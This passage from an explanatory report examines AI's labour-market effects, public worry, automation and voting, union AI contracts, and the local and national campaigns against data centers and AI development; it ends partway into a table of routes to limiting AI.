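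France shows a similar pattern. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, but it found no clear drop in total employment.

Canadian evidence gives reason for caution. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Young Canadians also had trouble getting hired in jobs with little exposure to AI. Companies worried about the economy often cut entry-level hiring first, since it is cheaper and less painful than firing people. That could account for part of the gap elsewhere too, particularly if exposed industries such as software had hired too many people before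 2022. A gap that appears in both the United States and France is harder to explain that way, but both countries had a technology boom and a sharp rise in interest rates.

Companies blame AI for few layoffs. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The total for those three and a half years is slightly more than the number of Americans who file for unemployment benefits in a single week when claims are low.

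The count could be too high or too low. An executive who has to cut costs may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient, while another may keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity. The count also leaves out reduced hiring, which is where the studies of young workers find most of the effect. Goldman thinks AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, but it estimates that construction work connected with data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend. These jobs raise the national total, but they don't do much for a graphic designer who lacks the skills for construction work.

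### Where the worry and the evidence disagree

Far more workers are worried than have lost a job to AI. If Gallup's 27% applies to the roughly 160 million Americans with jobs, about 43 million worry that their jobs will become obsolete, or about 200 for each layoff in Goldman's count.

Personal stories may make displacement seem more common than it is, because a small number of layoffs is enough for many people to know someone who was laid off. Berkowitz mentions an August survey by Axios and Generation Lab in which more than a quarter of young adults said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. Among 160 million workers, 208,000 layoffs is about one in 770. If a young adult knows 200 people with jobs, and the layoffs are spread at random, the chance that at least one of them was laid off because of AI is about 23%.

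The groups who worry most overlap only partly with those AI seems to be affecting. Young workers are more worried than older ones, which fits the hiring evidence, but the gap existed before most of the recent hiring trends, so they can't have caused it. In August 2023, Gallup found that 28% of workers under 35 worried about their jobs becoming obsolete, compared with 14% of those 55 and over. The reason may be that young people expect more change or have less seniority to protect them.

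Worry by education matches exposure to AI even less well. In 2023, 32% of workers with no more than a high school education were worried, compared with 20% of college graduates. By income, 36% of workers in households earning under $50,000 were worried, compared with 17% in those earning $100,000 or more. These numbers are rough because each of the two more worried groups included only about 80 respondents. Still, many of the jobs most exposed to AI are in offices and require a degree. Workers with less money may worry about technology because losing any job would hurt them more, whether or not AI is likely to take it.

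The worried workers may still be right, because Gallup asks about the near future and employment statistics describe the recent past. AI systems can now do much longer and harder tasks than they could when most of the layoffs in Goldman's count took place, and companies usually take some time to reorganize around a new tool. Even if the worry is justified, unemployment might be one of the last measures to change, because companies can shrink by not replacing workers who leave, as they did under the union contracts of the 1960s.

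For now, anxiety about AI is widespread in the United States, but measured job displacement is fairly low. Nearly the opposite happened in American manufacturing after 1987, when many jobs disappeared with little public worry about machines. In the Swing parishes, men who had lost their winter threshing knew which farm, and often which machine, was responsible. A graduate today who gets no reply to a hundred job applications may suspect AI, but usually can't find out whether it was the reason.

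## What do people threatened by automation ask of politics?

The best evidence on how automation affects voting is about industrial robots, which have spread through factories since the 1990s. People whose work robots could do became more likely to support the radical right, meaning nationalist parties that campaign heavily on immigration. Voting has not clearly followed the same pattern with AI.

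### Robots and the radical right

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied voters in Western Europe between the late 1990s and 2016. To measure each person's exposure to automation, they estimated which jobs that person would probably have held before robots spread, given their education, other personal characteristics and region. Current jobs would have been misleading, because robots might already have pushed some workers out of factories. They combined these estimates with how easily machines could do those jobs and how quickly the country was adopting robots.

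Suppose, with invented figures, that men like a particular voter once had a 60% chance of a factory job, which scores 0.8 for ease of automation, and a 40% chance of a shop job, which scores 0.2. That voter's average score is 0.56. A similar man in a region with few factories might have had a 10% chance of the factory job and a 90% chance of the shop job, for an average of 0.26. If both men faced the same pace of robot adoption, the first would count as more than twice as exposed, whatever job he held by then.

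According to Bocconi University, where the three researchers worked, people at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th. That is a big difference, since these parties averaged only about 5% support. But in a typical region, such as Lombardy in 2006, even the most and least exposed people differed by only about 3 points, so some of the 3.5 points probably reflects differences between regions, countries and years.

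The link remained when the researchers allowed for traditional values, fear of losing status and hostility to immigrants. An earlier version, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig's *We Were The Robots* (2019), also found that people exposed to automation were less satisfied with democracy and less confident that they could influence politics.

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, asked whether robots had helped Donald Trump win the 2016 American election. They divided the mainland United States into 722 local labor markets. They estimated how much each market's exposure to robots had grown from 2011 to 2015, using its mix of industries and the number of robots those industries had added nationally. They then looked at how much the Republican share of the vote had risen since 2012.

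Before any adjustments, the Republican share rose 1.33 points more in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. The gap shrank to about 0.36 points, with a margin of error from about 0.05 to 0.7, when the researchers compared counties within the same state and adjusted for education, race, manufacturing, Chinese imports and other differences. They also found a link when they predicted exposure from each area's industries in 1980, which recent local troubles could not have affected.

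Even a small effect can decide a close election. Axios' *Robots may have given Trump an edge in 2016* (2018) reports the researchers' calculation that if robot use had barely grown, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the Electoral College by 278 votes to 260. But Trump won each of those states by less than a point, so many other things could have changed the result. The calculation also applies a difference between counties to the whole country. Without robots, some factories might have closed or moved abroad, which could have helped Trump just as much.

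The United States had only about 1.7 industrial robots per thousand workers in 2015, so some of the apparent effect of robots may come from the longer decline of factory towns. Frey and colleagues themselves advise caution. The European study is better evidence because it has data on individual voters, though it also relies on estimates of their exposure.

### Has AI had the same effect on votes?

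In the United States, AI may have helped the left. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) found that AI adoption raised the Democratic vote share in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. They think AI improved local economies, which moved moderates towards the Democrats, and created jobs that attracted educated newcomers who already leaned left. The first explanation fits 2024 better than 2020, when voters pleased with the economy would normally have rewarded a Republican president.

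Brookings, a think tank, summarizes the result as a link between Democratic votes and job postings that mention AI skills. Companies in counties with many such postings are hiring people to build or use AI, so we can learn very little from the link about how people vote after losing work to it.

The European studies have conflicting results. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* found that Western Europeans in occupations more exposed to AI were less likely to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. *How does AI automation impact workers’ political behaviour?* found that exposed workers in 26 European countries were more likely to support the radical right. The second study used surveys from before the release of ChatGPT and measured exposure by comparing the tasks in each occupation with the abilities described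 in patents.

All of this concerns the tasks AI could do or the places adopting it. Many exposed workers have degrees and good salaries. Most have not lost anything yet, and their votes could change if they do.

### What people want when they learn about automation

Votes are a poor guide to what people want done about machines, so researchers have also used experiments. Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, ran three to test whether learning about automation changed people's politics. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019), greater awareness of workplace automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for it.

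Zhang and Anil Menon later gave people forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive at dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but did not meaningfully change their support for government responses such as retraining.

Reassuring people does not reliably reduce their demands either. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2022) surveyed 5,147 workers and job seekers in the United States and Germany in early 2019. One group read about research that had found no overall loss of jobs from robots. Their concern about rising unemployment fell slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, but on average they wanted as much from the government as before.

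The effect varied with people's prior expectations. Those who had expected technology to make human work more valuable wanted less government help after reading the information, while those who had expected little change wanted somewhat more. Pessimists became less worried about unemployment but wanted as much government help as before. Arntz and colleagues suggest that some people may be more willing to support a policy when the problem seems small enough for it to solve.

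In the same survey, though, Americans who were one standard deviation more worried about losing their own job to automation wanted 0.14 standard deviations more redistribution. An insecure life may make people both worry about automation and favor government help, in which case changing the worry alone would have little effect on their politics. Or a few paragraphs in a survey may be too weak to change anyone's politics.

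At least one experiment did find an effect. *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), a column by the researchers reposted on Naked Capitalism, reports that fear of automation made workers want higher taxes and more redistribution. They also planned to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation. In Hirschman's terms, they preferred voice to exit, although saying in a survey that you plan to join a union is much easier than joining one.

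### Demands to limit the technology

Most of these experiments asked about compensation, such as retraining or redistribution, so they could have missed people who wanted limits on automation itself. Frey and colleagues cite a 2017 Pew survey that asked about limits directly. It found that 58% of Americans wanted to restrict how many jobs businesses could replace with machines, even if the machines were better and cheaper.

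People may also react more strongly when they can see the threat to their own work. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes an unpublished experiment in which workers watched a video of an AI system doing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The video raised support for an automation tax and for regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution.

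Using AI seems to have a different effect. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment in which some of 1,041 British adults used generative AI and the others did not. Those who used it felt no more at risk and liked the technology better, but became more supportive of progressive social policy.

Chueri and Törnberg cite several studies that found support for slowing or regulating technological change, including Heinrich and Witko's *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2025). Other people want faster change, and Kuo and colleagues study them in *Who wants to accelerate digitalization?* (2026). Politicians therefore hear conflicting demands from the public, in addition to the demands of businesses.

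Jacobs found that people's politics also vary with their reasons for working. Workers who mainly value their job for the pay were the most negative about AI's political effects and the most in favor of redistribution. But when workers expected AI to harm jobs in their own industry, the belief that the political system is "rigged" rose most steeply among those who value work for its purpose, companionship or status. These are associations, and people who already distrust the system may also expect the worst from AI. If the threat does cause the distrust, that is another reason to doubt that money alone would be enough.

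Some of the discontent may never become a demand for a particular policy. Labroots' *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy* (2026) describes research from Germany and Austria that linked the belief that AI replaces jobs to lower trust in democracy.

### Many people want action, but few sign a petition

Battiston and colleagues tested whether people would act on their opinions. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation from a fictional politician, while a control group read nothing. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and 45% said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

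Only about 3% of the whole sample signed. People got the link at the end of the survey, some time after choosing a petition, so many may have just closed the page. Even so, a politician who relied on the 45% figure would have badly overestimated how many people were ready to act. Just over half of the signatures went to the balanced petition, which asked the government both to promote AI and to protect workers. The pessimistic petition got 36% and the optimistic one 12%.

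The pessimistic statement included a promise to protect workers. It raised the share of people who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points and the share who mentioned job losses by 12.1, but it did not clearly make people more willing to sign anything. The optimistic and balanced statements made them about 3 points less willing. In a second survey of some of the same people about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

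People over 65 reacted differently. After reading the pessimistic statement, they were 7.7 percentage points more likely to choose the pessimistic petition. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the researchers compared many groups. Most people that age have retired, so they were probably worried about other people's jobs. Personal exposure to automation may therefore be a poor predictor of who will campaign against it.

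### Blaming trade and immigration

Threatened workers may also ask politicians to restrict immigration and trade rather than machines. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that in Zhang's experiments, people who learned that automation was by far the bigger risk to jobs still opposed immigration and trade. *Misattributed blame*, a study of attitudes to globalization, argues that people who are losing economically often blame the wrong cause and then demand policies that do little for them. This would help explain why workers in easily automated American jobs opposed imports and immigrants, while hardly anyone in the 2016 election survey named automation as the country's main problem.

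People do recognize technology as a cause when somebody suggests it. Frey and colleagues cite a 2014 survey that gave out-of-work Americans aged 25 to 54 a list of possible reasons. Technology replacing jobs was among the reasons selected by 35%, slightly more than the 32% who selected jobs going overseas. Perhaps people seldom mention technology unprompted because they think a government could stop trade and immigration but see automation as something that just happens.

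Politicians have encouraged that view by talking much more about borders and tariffs than about robots. They may have good reason to. Battiston and colleagues cite research by Borwein and others, which found that promises to protect workers from automation win less support than promises to protect them from offshoring. The decline of unions may also matter. Piero Stanig, who worked on the European robot study, suspects it partly explains why economic distress moved voters to the right, according to PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*. A union can tell its members that a machine is the problem and negotiate over it, as the longshoremen's union did in 1960. Workers without a union are more likely to hear from a political candidate what is causing their problems.

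But "misattributed" is too strong a word for some of these voters. Many American factory workers also lost their jobs to imports, and people oppose immigration for reasons that have nothing to do with work. Someone who learns that automation is the bigger threat can still reasonably care about a smaller one. Zhang's results show that blame is hard to shift, but some of the people who blamed trade may have been right.

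AI may be easier to blame than factory robots were, because millions of people use it themselves and companies advertise what it can do. Some people will then blame it wrongly, for example when employers stop hiring because of high interest rates.

### What the parties offer

Politicians have said little about AI and work so far. In the 33 parliaments that Chueri and Törnberg studied, the subject took up about 0.2% of speeches in 2023 and 0.6% in early 2026. They found 5,317 such speeches. A language model sorted them without information about the speaker's party, and its labels for whether a speech was about AI and work matched a human coder's about 98% of the time.

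Speakers most often proposed investing in AI or helping people and companies adopt it (55.2% of proposed responses), followed by regulation and restriction (21.8%), training (20.6%) and compensation (2.3%). Parties gave the subject similar amounts of attention but disagreed about what AI means for workers. A single speech could describe both a threat and an opportunity.

| Party family | How its speeches described AI's effect on work | Main response |
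|---|---|---|
| Radical left | About 90% described a threat, fewer than a third an opportunity | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | More often a threat than an opportunity | Regulation and investment about equally |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Investment and adoption |
| Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats and the radical right | 80–86% described an opportunity, about a third a threat | Investment and adoption |

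Only the radical left clearly prefers restriction. Even the 21.8% overstates how often politicians want to protect jobs, because the largest part of it, 36%, was about copyright, the media and creative work. Safeguards against displacement made up 27% of it, or about 6% of all responses. That is still more than twice the share for compensation, which was mentioned only 125 times, mostly as income support and otherwise as shorter working hours.

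Parties in government were more favorable to adoption than parties in opposition, even after Chueri and Törnberg controlled for party family and country. A party that demands restrictions in opposition might therefore want fewer of them once it is responsible for economic growth, but the study didn't test this because it doesn't follow parties in and out of office.

Radical-right parties gained votes from people exposed to robots, but their speeches about AI are surprisingly close to those of the mainstream right, with talk of national competitiveness and the danger of falling behind other countries. A former factory worker who votes for them may get tougher immigration policy, but is unlikely to get limits on automation.

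Battiston and colleagues think parties have good reasons to avoid the issue. Nobody knows yet who will lose out from AI in the long term, so a party can't easily decide whom to promise protection. Most voters also seem to hold moderate views, which makes AI less useful to a party that wants to divide the electorate. These explanations fit the low number of signatures, but the survey dates from late 2024, and both AI and public worry about it have grown considerably since.

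Voters threatened by automation who want AI restricted at work can support radical left parties, in countries that have them, and some green parties. But these voters may dislike the rest of the party's program, and most of these parties are too small to govern alone. Americans effectively have only two parties, so they depend more on individual politicians such as Bernie Sanders, whose staff warned in an October 2025 report that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. Voters who want compensation have even fewer options.

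Chueri and Törnberg do not conclude that parties are failing to represent these voters, because studies of voters and of parties cover different countries and years. Parties could also change their positions quickly if many people visibly lose their jobs to AI. The radical right might find this easiest, since many workers harmed by automation with robots already support it and it would only have to start blaming AI companies as well.

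## Who is organizing against AI now, and what have they won?

Political parties have offered little to workers who want limits on AI, but unions and local campaigners have won some. A few unions have negotiated contracts that restrict how employers use AI. Residents of many American towns have stopped companies from building data centers, though usually for reasons that have little to do with jobs.

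### What the union contracts restrict

The best-known contracts on AI came out of Hollywood in 2023. The Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, struck for 148 days, partly over AI. The guild's summary of the deal includes the rule that "AI can't write or rewrite literary material", which is mainly a rule about pay and credit. A writer who adapts existing material usually earns less than one who starts from nothing, so a studio could have generated a bad script with AI and paid a writer less to fix it. Under the contract, AI output did not count as source material, so the writer kept the full fee and credit. Studios also could not force writers to use AI, and had to disclose any AI-generated material they gave them. Writers could still use AI if the studio agreed.

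The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days that year. Its contract required studios to get an actor's consent before making or using a digital replica of them, and to pay for it. The contract did not forbid wholly artificial performers, but studios that wanted to use one in place of a human had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

After a strike of almost a year, video game performers won a contract clause in 2025 that lets them withdraw consent for a company to generate new material with their digital replicas during a strike. Without it, an employer could keep production going with replicas of the strikers.

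Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts have the strictest terms. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, struck for three days in October 2024 and ratified a six-year contract the following February. The contract keeps a ban on fully automated equipment, meaning machinery "devoid of human interaction". Employers can bring in semi-automated cranes, but according to press reports, they must add at least one union job for each additional crane. Unlike the West Coast longshoremen in 1960, the eastern union has so far refused to give up its protections for money. However, its contract covers port machinery in general, most of which does not use AI.

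The Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, have had less success with driverless vehicles. In 2023 and 2024 they persuaded California's legislature to pass bills requiring a trained human operator in heavy autonomous trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. A strike can stop a company that employs Teamsters, but it puts little pressure on a new trucking company that has no drivers.

More unions raised AI in 2026. On May 20, journalists in the New York Times Guild rallied outside the newspaper's offices for better AI protections, along with healthcare, hybrid work and higher pay (Smith, 2026, *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*). Two large public-sector unions in Ontario, OPSEU and CUPE, brought AI terms into their contract talks, and an arbitration ruling showed employers resisting such terms (Canadian HR Reporter, 2026, *Ontario public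 sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table*). Other Canadian contracts deal with software that manages people (Wexler, 2026, *The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI*).

American unions and their allies are asking for compensation as well as a say over the technology. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, is publishing a series of policy briefs with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the main American union federation. The first covered unemployment insurance and a better safety net. The second, *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, argues that workers need "countervailing power" as employers introduce AI.

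None of this restricts AI at work in general. The strongest clauses cover writers, performers and dockworkers, who can shut down an expensive operation by walking out together. A copywriter who works alone for several clients has nobody to negotiate such a clause with.

### How many data centers have opponents stopped?

Opponents of data centers have won much more, at least on paper. The most widely quoted counts come from Data Center Watch, a research project that sells reports on the political risks of building data centers. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) reports that the number of opposition groups doubled to 833, in 49 states, at the start of 2026.

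| Period in 2026 | Who counted | What they counted | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed by local opposition | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April–June | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed by local opposition | 45 | $68 billion |
| July–September | Relae | Canceled after community pushback | 16 | $64 billion |

The first row is from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, the second from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), and the third from McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

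The decline in the table may not mean the movement is shrinking, because the rows are not all comparable. Relae left out delays, and its count of cancellations more than doubled from seven in the same quarter of 2025. The drop between the first two quarters is harder to dismiss, because the same group counted both. Opponents may have delayed fewer projects in the spring, or developers may have stopped proposing projects in hostile places.

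Counting delays also inflates the totals. Stan's headline figure of 75 projects blocked by campaigners includes some that were only delayed and might still go ahead. Relae's count of 16 cancellations is firmer. Local governments formally denied seven of those projects and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Even a canceled project may reappear in another county, and the investment figures are for planned spending that might never have happened anyway.

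### Bans, pauses and ballots

On November 3, 2026, voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and favored limits in 40 of them (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, so about half of the measures directly stopped some construction. Nine were advisory votes with no legal force, including all seven in Illinois. Four were about rezoning separate pieces of land in one Ohio town.

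These votes were not a random sample of the country. Ohio had 21 of them, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), and a measure often reaches the ballot because opponents have already organized. Still, winning 40 out of 41 is remarkable. Trapnell also cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University that found 71% of Ohioans in favor of a temporary ban on new data centers. In Monterey Park, California, where residents had been fighting a particular project for months, a permanent citywide ban passed with 88% of the vote, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

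State governments have been more cautious. Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium, on data centers above 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026). In July, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered a pause of up to one year on environmental permits for projects of 50 megawatts or more. The legislature had passed a broader bill that started at 20 megawatts, which a member of Hochul's staff called "complicated", according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026).

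New York is a fairly easy place to pause data center construction because its market is relatively small. Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale* reports that the New York and New Jersey market had 657 megawatts in operation at the end of 2025, while Virginia had 11,275, about 17 times as much. Virginia's governor has announced stricter accountability for data center projects rather than a pause, according to *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026). Still, New York's order could affect a lot of planned construction, because the state had only four of the largest type of data center and developers had applied to build 39 more.

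Republican areas have also acted. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) notes that Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered a pause on electricity grid connections while the state carried out an audit. Officials in Independence County, Arkansas, imposed a moratorium through 2031, citing the local water supply, although nobody had proposed a specific project there.

### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

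The most ambitious proposal is the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, the bill by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez. It would stop companies from building or upgrading any data center used to develop or run AI models "at scale". It would also cover large data centers with equipment suited to AI, whatever their owners use them for. The pause would have no fixed end date. Congress would first have to pass laws that meet three sets of conditions and then expressly lift it:

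- The federal government must review AI products before release and approve them as safe.
- Workers must benefit from AI's economic gains. This includes sharing the companies' wealth with the public and "putting policies in place to prevent job displacement".
- New data centers must not raise household energy bills or harm the environment. They must create union jobs and receive no subsidies, and the communities affected must be able to reject them.

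The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI to countries without comparable laws, apparently to stop companies from simply building abroad.

Unlike most of the local campaigns, the bill makes jobs a central concern. It opens with ten warnings about AI, nearly all of which quote business leaders or report on them. Six are about machines replacing workers, and only one is about the size and electricity use of a particular data center. The condition on displacement could be very demanding or fairly easy to meet, because Congress would decide whether "policies in place to prevent" it meant something as strict as a ban on AI layoffs or as modest as a training program.

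Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24, and LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists 15 sponsors, all Democrats, in a chamber of 435. A week after the bill's introduction, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that the committee responsible for energy was about to vote on data center legislation without considering a moratorium. After the November elections, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national pause, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The same week, *Daily on Energy* (Patteson and Merino, 2026) reported that the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, was still firmly against one.

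Supporters of a pause have different reasons for wanting one. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on that committee, wants a moratorium until data centers can be kept from harming "our nation's air, water, and power bills", according to his office's *Pallone Supports National AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). A law that protected all three might satisfy him without helping displaced office workers.

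### Is it about jobs or the neighborhood?

Most of the evidence suggests opponents care more about their surroundings. In Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026), half of opponents mentioned excessive use of resources, with 18% naming water and 18% naming energy. Pollution, including noise, was mentioned by 16%. About one in five worried about quality of life nearby, for example because of traffic or because they wanted the land used for something else.

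Electricity bills may not be people's main worry about data centers, although politicians give them the most attention. Polling described in the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) found that people were more concerned about what a data center would do to life in their community. "Water" and "power" were by far the most common words in the responses that the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* collected. "Jobs" came up too, but people who mentioned them may have meant the jobs a data center would create.

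The Virginia researchers also asked people who opposed a local data center or had no opinion how much money it would take to win their support. The median answer was $10,000, though some refused any amount. If these answers are honest, many people want compensation for living next to a large building and would accept the AI inside it.

This fits the writer Matthew Yglesias's view, cited in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, that the opposition is mostly NIMBYism (from "not in my backyard"), the habit of fighting any construction near one's home. *Nobody Wants Data Centers in Their Backyard* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, comes close to agreeing. It calls the opposition "entirely predictable" because people dislike noisy industrial buildings and higher utility bills.

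The best evidence for this view is timing. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* reports that opposition to a local data center rose 12 points after March, while expectations of AI hardly changed. If fear of AI had caused the rise, that fear should probably have grown too. But expectations were already bleak, especially for employment, where those expecting harm outnumbered those expecting benefits by 46 points. People who already dislike AI may tolerate less noise from a data center than from a car factory that hired their neighbors.

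NIMBYism is also a poor explanation for bans in places where nobody has proposed to build, or for the 71% of Ohioans who want a statewide pause. Shared electricity grids could explain some of this, since a data center fifty miles away can still affect a household's bill. Not every canceled data center should be counted as a protest over jobs, but AI's reputation probably has something to do with the opposition.

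Organized labor is split as well. Mark McManus, president of a union of plumbers and pipefitters, said New York's moratorium "kills good-paying union jobs", according to Inside Climate News. A data center provides these workers with years of construction work, so they have little reason to join an office worker's campaign against one.

### Protests and campaigns to pause AI

A different group wants to stop AI development itself, and most of its members worry about more than jobs. In March 2023 more than 1,000 people, including Elon Musk and many researchers, signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its concerns included propaganda, the loss of human control, and whether we should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones". The companies did not pause. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua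 Bengio were among the signers of a later statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

Smaller groups have protested publicly. PauseAI organizes demonstrations in several countries, and members of Stop AI have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. In September 2025, a few activists went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Wired reported that in November, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside after an apparent threat from someone previously associated with Stop AI. Stop AI said it was committed to nonviolence.

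Crowds have also destroyed machines that use AI. People in San Francisco burned a driverless Waymo taxi in February 2024, and others burned several in Los Angeles in June 2025. The San Francisco crowd had gathered for Lunar New Year and the Los Angeles crowd was protesting against immigration raids, so these fires are poor evidence of a revolt over jobs.

Some writers now use the Luddites as a model. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) urges journalists, academics, teachers and lawmakers not to let companies alone decide how AI is used. It suggests peaceful methods, such as more critical reporting and clear rules on where AI may replace human decision-makers. The essay is less convincing when it says the Luddites' cause was about democracy, since the knitters' demands were mostly about their trade.

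### Laws on AI at work

Laws passed so far mostly limit how employers use AI to choose and manage workers, and seldom limit their right to replace workers with it. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and firing, and has barred uses that discriminate. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed a broader bill that would have required a human to review some automated decisions to discipline or dismiss workers.

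American parties differ even on these modest laws. According to *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, Democratic state legislators mainly propose limits on surveillance and automated decisions, while Republicans prefer to collect data on job losses and plan for training.

The European Union has gone further. OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026) explains that data protection law already covers automated management, and that newer rules address it directly. The EU's law on platform work, for example, requires a human to make any decision to dismiss a delivery rider or close their account. The EU's AI Act bans most systems designed to read workers' emotions. Under these rules, a company can still replace half its staff with software, as long as a person makes the decision.

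An Illinois law of August 2025 is one exception. It bars companies from offering therapy by AI and allows licensed therapists to use AI only for support tasks. Legislators passed it mainly to protect patients, but it also protects therapists from being replaced. Licensed professions are well placed to get such laws, as the medieval guilds were, because the state already restricts who may do the work.

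### The historical conditions today

**An existing organization** has the strongest evidence of the nine conditions behind earlier resistance, but most workers exposed to AI don't have one. Only about 10% of American workers belong to a union, and about 6% of those in the private sector. People who work from home may never have met their colleagues. They are a little like the home spinners in this way, although they can reach thousands of others online in a minute. Smith argues that technology workers will need to organize beyond labor law and their own workplaces. Data center opponents have built new organizations quickly, but they had the advantage of living near one another.

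**News of success nearby** is spreading opposition to data centers, much as it spread the Swing Riots. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, passed a six-month moratorium because developers had approached nearby towns. The Swing rioters mostly heard news from within walking distance, whereas a county in New Mexico can now copy one in Ohio. Nobody has tested this pattern with week-by-week data, so some of these places may have been reacting to the same national news.

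**Local loss of work** is mostly missing. The young people who seem to be losing out are scattered across the country, and many were never hired in the first place. A film set or a call center is more like a Swing village, because everyone there can see who has lost work.

**A lack of other work** is partly present. Unemployment is low, but so is hiring, so changing jobs is harder than the unemployment rate suggests. This should make people more likely to protest than to leave, but an unemployed graduate has no employer to strike against.

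**Allies and divisions among elites** are much more favorable than in 1812. Sanders and other members of Congress support limits, and lawyers, journalists and other exposed professionals know how to reach politicians. Some leaders of AI companies have also warned about their own technology, which mill owners did not do with the power loom. The Senate bill quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicting that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and cites him and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as open to slowing down if others did too. However, their companies have kept building while they wait for the others. Chueri and Törnberg found that in most parliaments only the radical left clearly prefers restriction.

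**A simultaneous shock** is only weakly present so far. There has been no slump or failed harvest, but people are unhappy about the cost of living, and electricity bills connect that complaint to AI.

**The removal of a right** matters most in creative work. Writers and actors believe that companies trained AI on their work, or copied their faces and voices, without permission. This complaint is new, since the shearing frames that croppers resented were not made from the croppers' own work. The complaint gives creative workers a claim to ownership as well as to a job, and helps explain why they organized before accountants did.

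Closed legal channels pushed the Luddites towards violence, but such channels are largely open to opponents of AI. They can vote, sue, strike and speak at zoning hearings, and they have mostly used these methods. Homeowners have much more access to these channels than employees without a union, who usually have no formal say in which software their employer buys.

Data centers give opponents of AI **a visible target within reach**, because each one has an address and needs a permit. But blocking a data center does less to protect local jobs than breaking a threshing machine did. A farmer whose thresher was broken had to hire people to thresh that winter's grain. If a town in Ohio keeps out a data center, an employer there can still replace its copywriters using one in Virginia.

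## Could anger over jobs limit AI development?

If enough towns and states kept out data centers, AI companies could run short of the computing power they need to train new models. Anger over displacement could also lead to rules on using AI in particular occupations, to taxes and compensation, or to direct limits on training more capable systems.

### Four routes to a limit

| Route | Who must agree | Closest past case | What it would slow |
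|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on data centers and power | Towns, counties and states, or Congress and the president for a national pause | The ban on mechanized spinning in Troyes | Development and deployment |
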